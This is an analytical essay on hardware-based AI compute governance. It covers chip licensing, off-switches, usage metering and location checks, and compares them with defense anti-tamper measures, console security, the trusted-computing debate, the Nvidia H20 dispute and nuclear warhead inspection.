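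Suppose a chip runs at 1.5 billion clock cycles per second, and the regulator wants to permit one day of continuous use, or about 130 trillion cycles. The regulator, or a company acting for it, signs a license for that amount with its secret key. The owner loads the license onto the chip. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer permanently stored in it, and the meter starts counting. The throttle takes effect at 130 trillion cycles unless the owner has loaded a new license. In a scheme from the research organization RAND that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance.

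The signature stops the owner from writing his own licenses, but he could still copy a real one. To prevent this, each license includes the device identity of one chip, and other chips reject it. Each license also has a number that increases with each new license. The chip stores the latest number and rejects licenses with older numbers, so the owner can't load an old license again.

This works only if the owner cannot replace the public key, change the device identity, turn back the meter or the record of the last license number, or run the chip at full speed after the throttle takes effect. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even cutting the power might help someone tamper with the mechanism.

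*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes security circuits that each generate a random 128-bit number. The regulator issues a license that is valid only for that number. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number would match an old one is about 1 in 10^25. A valid license adds to the circuit's usage allowance, and each operation subtracts one. The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so the owner gains nothing by switching it off to interrupt the count.

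When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work. To shut the chip down, the regulator only has to stop issuing licenses. This works even if the chip is offline in an unknown building, where a shutdown command might not reach it.

The main off-switch design has an important advantage over location verification because it keeps no secrets on the chip. Reading its circuits doesn't help the owner forge a license, so he has to change the chip instead. The design makes this harder by having thousands of security circuits each control a small but necessary part of the computation. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100, and the owner would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic they control. The argument is strong on paper, but nobody has yet tested it on a real AI chip with such circuits.

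This design depends on keeping the regulator's signing key secret. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licenses without touching a chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to sign each license and using different keys for different batches of chips.

The regulator also has to decide how long a license should last. A short license limits what an owner can do after breaking the rules, but it requires more renewals, and a network failure could stop legitimate work. The off-switch paper suggests licenses that last for days, which leaves time to restore a lost connection. *5G CATS* ties a much shorter permission to the chip's location. A chip that fails a location check suspends work until it passes the next one. Simulations showed that erasing the chip's key after one failed check instead would also disable compliant chips.

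### Usage metering

Even without a license, a meter can provide evidence. Governments have based reporting rules for AI training on the number of operations involved. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, and a US order that President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025 used 10^26. A chip with a trustworthy meter would count its operations over a set period, attach its identity to the total and sign the result. The regulator would add the totals from all the chips in a data center and compare the sum with the owner's declaration.

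O'Gara and colleagues list several things a chip could count. The use of its arithmetic units indicates how much matrix multiplication it has done, which is most of the computation in training a model. Data moving to and from memory reflects how the chip handles the model's weights and training data, and traffic between chips can reveal training spread over many of them. Energy and clock cycles show how heavily the owner has used the chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument that a regulator who wants only one measure should choose clock cycles, because they are relatively easy to count and harder to tamper with. Using several measures would let the regulator check one against another.

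According to Ansari, the H100 already counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and data transfers, and measures its power use. But its designers intended these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against an adversary. They might be enough for a cloud company that cooperates with its own government.

More secure designs put the counting somewhere the owner can't easily reach. One option is to use security circuits like those in the off-switch design. Ansari thinks that design's budget of 40,000 transistors per circuit looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. Another option is the enclosed processor from *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which would have access to all data going in and out of the AI chip. A single enclosure is easier to defend, but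 an attacker who defeats it gains access to everything it protects.

The owner must be unable to change or reset the count of a chip's work, run work that the count misses, or count the same job toward two different totals. Otherwise, the count can't help show that something did not happen. If a chip performed 100 units of work in a month, and the owner can prove that permitted jobs used all 100, the chip ran no secret jobs that month. But if the owner can count a 50-unit job twice, he can hide another 50 units of work.

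Even a perfect meter on each chip wouldn't show which chips were working on the same model. Ansari cites a calculation for BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. Its developers could have presented the training as 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 operations each. To detect this, the regulator would need records from all the data centers involved and a way to link the jobs. The number of operations is also an increasingly rough guide to what a model can do, because developers can transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one, or improve a finished model with less than 1% of the original training computation.

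A meter also can't report work on a chip the regulator doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence that the operator can't tamper with about computing work, but explicitly leaves out undeclared computers. Power use can reveal a large data center from outside, but it can't distinguish AI training from other work such as weather simulation. Software that recognizes AI training from power, network and processor activity reached 95% accuracy in one study that Ansari cites, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

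### How far the owner will go

The level of security these mechanisms need depends on whether the adversarial setting is minimal, covert or open. IAPS gives US technology companies as an example of minimal adversaries. They have little to gain from cheating and much to lose if caught, so even GPS might be good enough. For covert adversaries, such as international shell companies, IAPS calls for exceptionally secure hardware or software. For open adversaries, such as rogue states, it calls for provable security.

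An openly adversarial owner can defeat location verification and metering by refusing to respond. The regulator would learn that the chip had stopped responding, which might justify an investigation or sanctions, but the owner could keep using it. Only licenses, the third mechanism, would still have a direct effect, because a chip that doesn't respond eventually stops working. Licenses therefore also need the most protection, since an owner who expects to lose the use of his chips has a strong reason to attack the licensing mechanism.

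Ansari groups owners into three tiers by what they can do. Commercial firms would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or in the rules for checking licenses, which existing security features can in principle address if used well. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack some chips physically, but not on an industrial scale. States could take apart and alter individual chips in specialized laboratories, but even they would struggle to do this to thousands of chips. Ansari considers state tampering with the design or the factory a more serious danger, because it would affect an entire production run.

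Ansari concludes that evading the rules should cost firms and non-state groups more than following them, while an attack by a state should leave evidence. This depends on how many chips the owner wants to unlock. The off-switch paper's threat model includes a secret project with a billion-dollar budget. If the project spent all of it on unlocking chips, it would have $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, but only $1,000 per chip for a million. These averages assume that the project must attack each chip separately. If it found a method that worked on all of them at once, the total cost would hardly depend on the number of chips.

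The tiers and the settings don't match up neatly. A government that has signed a treaty may have a state's laboratories and still fear getting caught, while a small group that has already broken the law may not care. A regulator therefore needs to judge both the owner's budget and fear of discovery before choosing a mechanism.

### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 feasibility study sorts mechanisms into four ratings. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already have production systems or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that require research and development are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to implementation.

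| Mechanism | Rating | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by software timing | Near-term | Firmware and a network of landmarks |
| Location checks with strong tamper resistance | Requires R&D | Hardware that keeps the key from the owner |
| Licensing built on existing security features | Near-term | Protection against physical attack |
| Licensing and off-switches enforced in hardware | Requires R&D | New circuits in future chips |
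| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | A working prototype |

Ansari also rates the remote disabling of chips as politically speculative, because many countries would object to giving a foreign government that power.

Newer work is most encouraging about location checks. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald considered timing checks feasible within about a year. They called the method novel, meaning that export officials don't yet use it, and rated its effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspection. They also explained that an owner could evade it, and recommended it as a first line of detection, with inspections when something looks wrong. Their "high" rating therefore shouldn't be read as a claim that the check would withstand a state's attempts to evade it. The report originally came from IAPS, which had already favored the method in 2024, so it isn't independent support for it.

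Developers have demonstrated basic timing checks on H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, and cites an IAPS estimate that a full system would need 100 to 500 new servers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia said in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Timing checks are moving into commercial use, but widespread use alone wouldn't show that they can withstand an owner who attacks the chip.

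Licensing has commercial precedents too. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licenses to use certain processor features. A customer who defeats that system gets some features without paying, whereas a governance license might have to stop a billion-dollar secret project. The Chip Security Act, pending in the US Congress, would require companies to locate exported chips but not to disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill for the following year that would require advanced processors to have a license to operate.

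Better hardware will take longer than a software update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that location checks would take at least two more years if they need new AI chips with better security. A separate secure processor added beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. It could be much simpler than an AI chip and therefore easier to secure. But a regulator would first have to find the chips already in use, partly by relying on their owners to report them.

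## The argument that the two threat models are inverted

If one threat model simply inverts the other, the Pentagon's methods would seem to be of little use to a regulator. Written out in steps, though, the argument supports something more modest:

1. Defense chip assurance protects a chip's owner from the people who held the chip, or its design, earlier.
2. AI compute governance protects a third party from whoever holds the chip now.
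3. The worth of a security method depends on the adversary's access and time, and on whether the person who operates it wants it to work.
4. So nobody can assume that a method from defense assurance will work in AI compute governance.

O'Gara and colleagues come close to making this argument when they point out that "the users themselves could be attackers". Governance mechanisms would reuse existing parts, such as counters and protected memory, whose designers had other threats in mind. Once such a part can keep an owner from carrying out a valuable training run, it becomes a bigger target, and a successful attack on it does more harm. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want engineers to test these parts again before anyone relies on them.

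The fourth step leaves open whether the tests will fail against a different adversary, just as a vault's record against burglars doesn't show whether it would stop a manager who knows the combination. The only way to find out is to examine what the new adversary can do.

"Inverted" is also slightly inaccurate, because AI compute governance adds a third party, who neither made the chip nor holds it and has to rely on the company that made it. An exact inversion of the defense model would protect the supplier from the owner, as game consoles do by blocking pirated games.

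| Case | Protected party | Main adversary | Whom the protected party relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense chip assurance | Owner | Supplier | Its own engineers and inspectors |
| Anti-tamper on an exported weapon | Exporting government | The foreign owner, or whoever captures the weapon | The weapon's manufacturer |
| Game console | Manufacturer | Owner | Itself |
| AI compute governance | Regulator | Owner | The chip's manufacturer |

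### Weapons in other hands

An obvious problem with Premise 1 is that armies lose weapons and governments sell them. An enemy who recovers an unexploded missile can take it apart in his own laboratory and study it for years. The owner of an AI chip is in much the same position. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reports in *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) that a 1999 Defense Department policy asked the armed services to build anti-tamper protection into weapons with critical technologies that someone could exploit after export, theft or loss in combat.

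The Department of Defense's formal directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), applies to sales to foreign governments, direct commercial sales, transfers of surplus equipment and any other export that contains "critical program information", which is roughly the technical secrets that give a weapon its advantage. Anti-tamper protections should prevent or delay the development of countermeasures, unintended technology transfer, and changes to the system by someone who has reverse-engineered it. Officials have to confirm before export that the protections are in place, and people outside the weapon's program office have to evaluate them.

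The directive is partly meant to make exports possible. It supports selling some weapons to foreign governments on the understanding that anti-tamper measures will keep the secrets safe. O'Gara and colleagues hope for a similar bargain with AI chips, in which the United States might decide not to extend export controls to more countries if chips' locations can be reliably reported.

Foreign buyers know about the policy. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manages US arms sales to other governments. Its 2005 memo, *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, required every equipment sale to include a notice that the weapon may contain anti-tamper protection, and that this won't affect operations, maintenance or logistics if the buyer follows the technical documentation. DSCA moved the same wording into its standard terms in January 2011.

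That promise is the main difference from AI compute governance. The exporter hides a secret inside a weapon that the buyer can otherwise use as designed, so a buyer who only wants to fly the airplane or fire the missile has no reason to attack the protection. An operating license limits the use itself, so an owner who wants to do more with his chips always has a reason to attack it.

The two fields can also differ on what counts as success. If a captured missile erases its own software when somebody opens it, the United States has achieved its goal. An AI chip that erases its key when opened also achieves the regulator's goal if that goal was to stop the chip from working. But if the regulator wanted a trustworthy count of the chip's work last month, the erasure may destroy that evidence too. Experience with anti-tamper therefore seems more relevant to licensing than to metering.

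Some exported weapons limit what their owners can do with them. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* relays a December 2022 report that the United States had modified the rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire a longer-range American missile. The German broadcaster DW, which traces the report to an unnamed US official in the *Wall Street Journal*, says the limit would apply even if Ukraine bought the missiles elsewhere. Ukraine's missiles could reach about 80 km, and the ones it wanted could reach up to 300 km. This is very close to a governance mechanism, since a government was imposing a restriction that the owner openly wanted removed. But no public evidence shows how well the modification would have resisted a determined attempt to remove it, and Ukraine had good reasons not to antagonize its main arms supplier.

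According to DW, the United States put a cruder limit on the howitzers it sent Ukraine by leaving out satellite navigation and the computers that go with it, partly out of concern that Russia might capture and study that equipment. Ukraine's army soon fitted its own systems. Leaving a part out is a good way to keep it secret, but it restricts the owner only until he finds a substitute.

The F-35 fighter shows how an exporter can keep a hold over a weapon without any such device. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) reported that, after rumors in March 2025 that Washington could disable its allies' jets remotely, the program office insisted that "There is no kill switch". TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* also found no evidence of one, and argued that the United States doesn't need one. Many of the jet's electronics boxes are sealed for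 export control reasons and must go to designated facilities for repair. The data files that help a pilot avoid enemy air defenses depend on work in American facilities. Without this support, a country's jets would soon barely be able to do their job. Israel is the only operator that has negotiated the right to work outside the main support network, but it still needs spare parts from abroad.

An AI chip does not depend on its maker the way an F-35 does. Once it is in a rack with working software, it can keep computing until it wears out. An operating license would create that dependence artificially.

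Premise 1 is still true of hardware assurance as NSA defines it, because that definition concerns what an adversary may have done to a chip or its configuration. It is false of defense chip security as a whole, because the Pentagon has also had to think about hostile holders. The fourth step is therefore weaker against methods that come from anti-tamper work.

How useful this experience is remains hard to judge because the government doesn't publish which protections failed. GAO examined how the department chose its protections but did not evaluate whether they were sufficient. In 2008, the office in charge of the policy had four staff. Program managers decided largely on their own which technologies were critical, so a technology might be protected in one weapon and exposed in another. They also lacked the tools to judge how much protection was enough. The 2015 directive at least gave the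 department the formal policy that GAO had wanted.

### Owners who want to be believed

Many owners of AI chips have nothing to hide, and some would welcome a way to prove it, although Premise 2 makes the owner sound like a cheat. O'Gara and colleagues point out that location verification would let a company show cheaply that it still has the chips it bought. CNAS describes verification in general as a process in which a chip's user makes claims and someone else checks them.

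Rivals have an even stronger reason to want proof. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of their training runs. Each would prefer that both comply, but neither wants to be the only one that does. If they can't check on each other, both may break the agreement out of fear. Each country therefore wants its own chips to be credible almost as much as it wants the other's to be, because its compliance won't reassure a rival that can't verify it.

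Even so, a willing owner doesn't remove the adversary from the threat model. A proof is only convincing if a cheat could not have produced it. Suppose the regulator thinks that a fraction *q* of owners cheat, that honest owners always pass the check, and that a cheat passes with probability *f*. The chance that an owner who has just passed is a cheat is then

*qf* / (*qf* + 1 − *q*).

If one owner in ten cheats and every cheater can fool the chip (*f* = 1), the chance that an owner who passes is cheating is still 10%, so an honest owner gains nothing by passing. If only one cheater in ten can fool it, that chance falls to about 1.1%. An honest owner therefore has a reason to want a chip that even he could not fool.

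The difference is in how the owner behaves day to day. An honest company will help the mechanism work by installing security updates, letting inspectors in and repairing broken network links. But the regulator can't tell in advance which companies are honest. It might learn something from which ones volunteer for checks, but a refusal is weak evidence of guilt if the checks are expensive or could leak trade secrets, which O'Gara and colleagues say companies may well fear.

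The premise also leaves out the chipmaker. A regulator facing a hostile owner must still worry about the supplier, which designs and builds every governance mechanism. Ansari considers a state's tampering with the design or the factory more serious than its attacks on finished chips. A careless chipmaker could also leave a flaw that defeats the mechanism on every chip it sells.

An unwilling chipmaker is also a problem. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have them, though Nvidia has since developed software for locating chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that researchers may struggle even to test existing anti-tamper protections on AI chips without help from their designers, and suggest practicing on FPGAs instead. CNAS proposed winning over chip companies with promises about future access to export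 markets, which suggests the companies were not eager to cooperate.

Sometimes the owner and the designer are the same company, as with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and, according to O'Gara and colleagues, OpenAI. A regulator overseeing one of these companies faces a single party that can influence the chip's design before manufacture and then keeps the finished chip in its own building for years.

So AI compute governance adds a second adversary to the one that defense assurance already has. This is worse for the regulator than replacing one adversary with the other, because a chip property that protects against one can help the other. O'Gara and colleagues explain that as chips gain more layers and more complicated packaging, attackers find it harder to locate a particular security feature on a finished chip, but defenders also find it harder to spot a hidden Trojan.

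How much the second adversary matters depends on who is regulating. The US government can fine or prosecute an American chipmaker, so when it enforces its own export controls, it mostly has to worry about the company being careless or reluctant. Under a treaty, one side may have to rely on chips from companies that answer to the other side.

### Products whose buyers wanted the limits removed

Premise 3 is easier to test, because companies have been selling products with restrictions that customers dislike for decades. Game consoles, for example, block unapproved software. In February 2021, during a graphics card shortage, Nvidia roughly halved the RTX 3060's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum so that miners would leave the cards for gamers.

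| Product | On sale | What ended the limit | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | November 2001 | By May 2002 Andrew Huang, a graduate student, had published his extraction of a secret key | About six months |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | Devices for running copied games appeared in August 2010; in December hackers showed that they could sign software as if they were Sony | Just under four years |
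| Xbox One | November 2013 | Piracy had not become a problem by October 2019, when Microsoft's Tony Chen described its defenses in public | At least six years, nearly |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 | February 2021 | In March 2021 Nvidia released a driver without the limit by mistake | Under three weeks |
| Later Nvidia cards with a mining limit | May 2021 | In May 2022 mining software restored full speed | About a year, with partial workarounds earlier |

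These few well-known cases aren't a fair sample, but they show that an owner with physical possession of a device can't always break its security quickly. The Xbox One's security held far longer than the first Xbox's, although Microsoft was defending both against its own customers.

Nvidia's own driver removed the shortest-lived limit, without any attack by an owner. Once copies of that driver were circulating, miners could keep using them regardless of what Nvidia released next. Sony also made its signing key vulnerable by mistake. Both cases support the point about careless suppliers, and they show why the operator's aims matter. A miner who hears about a flaw will refuse the update that a radar crew would ask for. CNAS's design tries to deal with this by preventing the chip from running until its firmware is up to date.

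Some of the variation may come from how many people had a reason to attack. Until April 2010, Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux. The hackers who later broke the console's signatures argued that it had lasted so long because hobbyists, who did much of the skilled work on other consoles, already had what they wanted. The Xbox One also lets owners run their own programs, in a developer mode. The hackers' explanation is plausible but flattering to them, and the Xbox One also had much better hardware security than its predecessors, so we can't tell which cause explains its record. If the hackers are right, a regulator would benefit from leaving ordinary work on AI chips unrestricted, though this wouldn't deter an owner whose whole purpose is a forbidden training run.

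The contest between pay television companies and pirates lasted longer. DirecTV began broadcasting to American homes in 1994, and a smart card in each receiver controlled which channels the customer could watch. Within a few years pirates were selling altered cards, and they broke the replacement cards as well. On January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent a satellite signal that permanently disabled huge numbers of altered cards. The company could recover from some security failures because it could reach every receiver in use and mail customers new cards cheaply. A regulator can't replace everyone's AI chips this way. Much of the research on protecting devices against the people who hold them concerns small, low-power chips like those in smart cards, according to O'Gara and colleagues, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts.

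A limit only has to last as long as the owner has a use for breaking it. Nvidia's limit stopped mattering when Ethereum stopped relying on mining in September 2022. If an AI chip is useful for about three years, a mechanism that holds for four years after the chip model goes on sale would cover a chip bought on the first day for its whole working life, but would cover a chip bought two years later for only two of its three years.

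The comparison with game consoles understates the threat in one way and overstates it in another. A console buyer had a few hundred dollars at stake, while an owner of 10,000 AI chips at $30,000 each has $300 million at stake and could pay for an attack that no hobbyist could attempt. But people who broke consoles often published their methods, and people who used those methods risked little more than losing access to online games. A company that breaks a government's rules has much more to lose if it is discovered.

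### The trusted-computing dispute

People had a version of this argument about security hardware in PCs twenty years before anyone proposed such hardware for AI chips. In 1999 computer companies including IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to add it to ordinary PCs, and in 2003 the Trusted Computing Group took over the alliance's work. The main component was the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and attests to the software the computer has started. *The EFF's report on trusted computing*, on the Linux news site LWN, also describes "memory curtaining", which would stop even the core of the operating system from changing another program's memory.

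Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, attacked these plans in a widely read 2002 FAQ. He argued that they would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. He also pointed out that the US military calls a component "trusted" if its failure can break a system's security, so the label doesn't show that a chip is secure.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took a more measured view, accepting that computer security was a real problem and that new hardware could help. But in *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) objected that the leading proposals would also let third parties enforce their policies on people's computers "against the users' wishes". A music service, for instance, could refuse to send a song to any computer whose attestation showed software that could copy it, although the owner would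 still be free to run that software.

Defenders replied that owners would keep control because they could choose whether to turn the technology on. Intel drafted a policy on owner choice for its own version, LaGrande Technology. *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (Schoen, 2003) responded that Intel's policy contained good practices but could not prevent abuse, since even a voluntary feature can reduce an owner's control. If enough services require attestation, owners have little real choice about turning it off. The industry partly conceded the point. EFF (2004) noted that the Trusted Computing Group's own statement of principles mentioned a shift in the balance of power within the PC, along with threats to competition.

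David Safford of IBM gave another reply in 2002, which bears on premise 3. He argued that the TPM was a poor tool for controlling owners because its designers had built it to protect the owner's keys from malicious software, not to withstand physical attack by the owner. This was a reasonable defense of the TPM, but it should worry anyone who hopes to reuse such hardware for governance. Nvidia's confidential computing isn't designed to withstand physical attack by the owner either.

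Both sides turned out to be partly right. PCs with TPMs became common, and owners can still install what they like on most of them. But CNAS mentions that many multiplayer games now use the TPM to stop players from cheating, and that the iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorized applications. CNAS offers these examples as evidence that much of the technology for governing AI chips already exists, though someone who shared Schoen's worries could cite them as evidence that he was right. The complaint continues in *Demon-haunted computers are back, baby* (Doctorow, 2024), which mocks a security system that "treats the computer's owner as an attacker".

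Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed a compromise that would separate the two purposes. The owner, and nobody else, could order the computer to send an inaccurate attestation. He could still use the hardware to find out whether somebody had altered his machine, but outsiders could no longer use it to police him. *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, welcomed the idea because it would keep most of the security benefits and remove most of the harm. Schoen reported that the companies resisted it. Jordan Lampe, a reader of the Princeton post, asked why owners needed the companies to add an override at all, given that people had installed mod chips in game consoles to remove their limits.

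The override is a good solution for a PC whose owner is the party being protected. On an AI chip, it would let an owner in Shanghai report that the chip was in Singapore, so the regulator would have no reason to believe any report. No setting of the override satisfies both parties, because the regulator needs reports that the owner can't falsify.

Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2003), compared the override with keeping attestation accurate and using the law to stop companies from misusing it. He wasn't sure which was better, and guessed that lawyers would tend to prefer the law and technologists the override. Owners of AI chips have fewer options. If they have to accept accurate attestation, they can ask for legal limits on how the regulator uses it, or for a chip that reveals as little as possible, but not for an override that lets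 them falsify it.

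## Chips that owner and regulator must both be able to trust

A government may distrust the owner of an AI chip while the owner distrusts the company that made it. Both suspicions surfaced in July 2025 over the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location, while China's cybersecurity regulator wanted to know whether the H20 could already be tracked.

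### The dispute over the H20

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Between those decisions, Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act (Tang, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025). The White House's AI Action Plan then recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

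Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) describes the Chinese response. On July 21 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have deliberately built backdoors into their chips, and suggested domestic chips for sensitive posts. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the H20's "backdoor" risks and submit supporting documents. The agency mentioned the American lawmakers' demand for tracking, and said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs thought it could lead to a formal security review like the one the American memory-chip maker Micron failed in 2023.

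Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to Tang.

The regulator's public case was weak. It named no experts and published no technical evidence, and a bill about future chips doesn't show what is inside the H20. But the regulator's general worry was reasonable. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let someone deactivate smuggled chips in countries under export controls, which is the kind of capability the regulator was asking about. In its standard for American weapons, the NSA is wary of any foreign-owned supplier, and by that standard a Chinese buyer should worry about Nvidia.

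Nvidia couldn't prove its denial either. The chip's design is a trade secret, and comparing the chip with its design wouldn't expose a feature that Nvidia had included on purpose.

So the H20 had two threat models. Washington saw the Chinese owner as the potential adversary, and a signed location report would protect the regulator. In Beijing's threat model, the owner needed protection from Nvidia, the supplier, and the US government behind it, so the same report would be an attack.

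Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12 that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. A day later Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips and servers. The trackers were separate devices rather than circuits on the chips, but they probably made Nvidia's reassurances harder to believe.

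### How Nvidia's position changed

The denial that August by Nvidia's chief security officer covered more than the H20 chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It accepted optional software, such as monitoring tools, if customers know about it and consent.

Nvidia's location software fit this description in December 2025, because customers could choose whether to install it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia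 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system already covered more than 100,000 data-center processors. Nvidia will use it to verify chips' identities and locations during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, and will also inspect some sites in person. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's 2025 denial, since a location report doesn't give anyone control of the chip.

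The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The Act wouldn't necessarily require adding anything to the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists data center visits and certification by an American company as alternatives to timing-based location checks. A visit may be intrusive, but it doesn't add a circuit that the owner would have to trust.

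An early version also tried to reassure owners. It prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But the early version also told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study stronger mechanisms, including limits on performance, which they could require within two years. A foreign owner could reasonably see location checks as a step toward those limits.

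### Trojan, backdoor or governance mechanism

Both governments were talking about features that serve someone other than the owner. Three questions help distinguish an attack from a governance mechanism: did anyone disclose the feature, did the owner consent to it, and who can trigger it?

A saboteur hides a hardware Trojan from the owner and controls its trigger. A backdoor is a way, usually secret, around a system's normal access controls. The terms overlap because a saboteur can use a Trojan to add a backdoor. But a company that designs a secret entrance into its chip from the beginning has made a backdoor without altering the design. A governance mechanism could use the same circuit, but the owner would know about it before buying.

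| Feature | Disclosed? | Did the owner consent? | Who can trigger it? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published operating license | Yes | Yes, as a condition of purchase | The regulator, by not renewing the license | Governance mechanism |
| Secret location beacon | No | No | Whoever built it or knows its signal | Backdoor, and a Trojan if a saboteur added it |
| Remote off-switch | Depends on the case | Only if disclosed | Anyone with the key, including a thief | Governance mechanism if disclosed and agreed; otherwise a backdoor |
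| Off-switch that a defense department orders for its own AI cluster | Yes, to the department | Yes | The department | The owner's own security feature |

Licenses and off-switches can both stop a chip, but they fail differently when someone steals the regulator's key. The thief can use a licensing key to keep forbidden chips running, which hurts the regulator, or a shutdown key to stop other people's chips, which hurts the owners. An owner who has to accept some form of control should therefore prefer the license, as long as the regulator keeps renewing it.

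The defense cluster shows why disclosure isn't enough. Suppose the Department of Defense buys commercial AI chips that need licenses from the Commerce Department. It has read the specification, so it expects the license requirement. But NSA's definition of hardware assurance also covers known weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, and an attack on the Commerce Department's licensing servers could eventually stop military computers. The Department of Defense would want to issue its own licenses or permanently disable the requirement. The Chip Security Act applies only to exports, but a chipmaker might put the same circuits in every chip to avoid making two designs.

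Consent is the hardest of the three to judge. A cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips may have little choice about Nvidia's terms, much as Schoen warned in the dispute over trusted computing. Someone who buys a used chip may never have seen the terms. A regulator could require sellers to disclose the mechanism at every sale, which would inform buyers but wouldn't give them more bargaining power.

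Nvidia uses "backdoor" more broadly. Its main example is the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed to encrypt telephone calls. Under the plan the US government announced in 1993, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that officials with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. The government disclosed this arrangement and nobody had to buy the chip, but Nvidia still calls it a backdoor because someone other than the user could decrypt the calls.

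The Clipper chip, which privacy advocates distrusted because it gave officials access, also couldn't guarantee that access when owners were uncooperative. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could forge the data that officials needed to identify the right key. Only a 16-bit checksum protected that data, so a computer could try all 65,536 possible values. The user could then keep the strong encryption without giving the government access.

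### How to inspect a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for a device that must satisfy two parties who distrust each other. Suppose a country agrees to dismantle some of its warheads, and foreign inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. A radiation detector could distinguish a warhead from a dummy, but the raw measurements would also reveal design secrets.

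The host country has to be sure that the detector has no way to leak information, such as a hidden recorder or transmitter. Specialists call this certification. The inspectors need what is called authentication, which is assurance that nobody has rigged the detector to approve a dummy, for example with a hidden switch.

An information barrier guards against leaks by keeping the measurements inside a sealed device. The device's only output is a green light if the object meets agreed criteria, or a red light if it doesn't. This makes authentication harder, because the inspectors can't see the measurements.

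Joint design helps both sides. They agree on the drawings, parts and software, and keep the device simple enough for their engineers to understand completely.

The inspectors still need to know that the device in the room matches the drawings. They can't take it home after it has measured a warhead, because it might have stored something secret. Instead, the host can supply several identical devices and let the inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and another to take apart in their own laboratory. The host doesn't know which device they will take apart, so it risks being caught if it rigs any of them. The device that measured the warhead stays with the host, who can destroy it.

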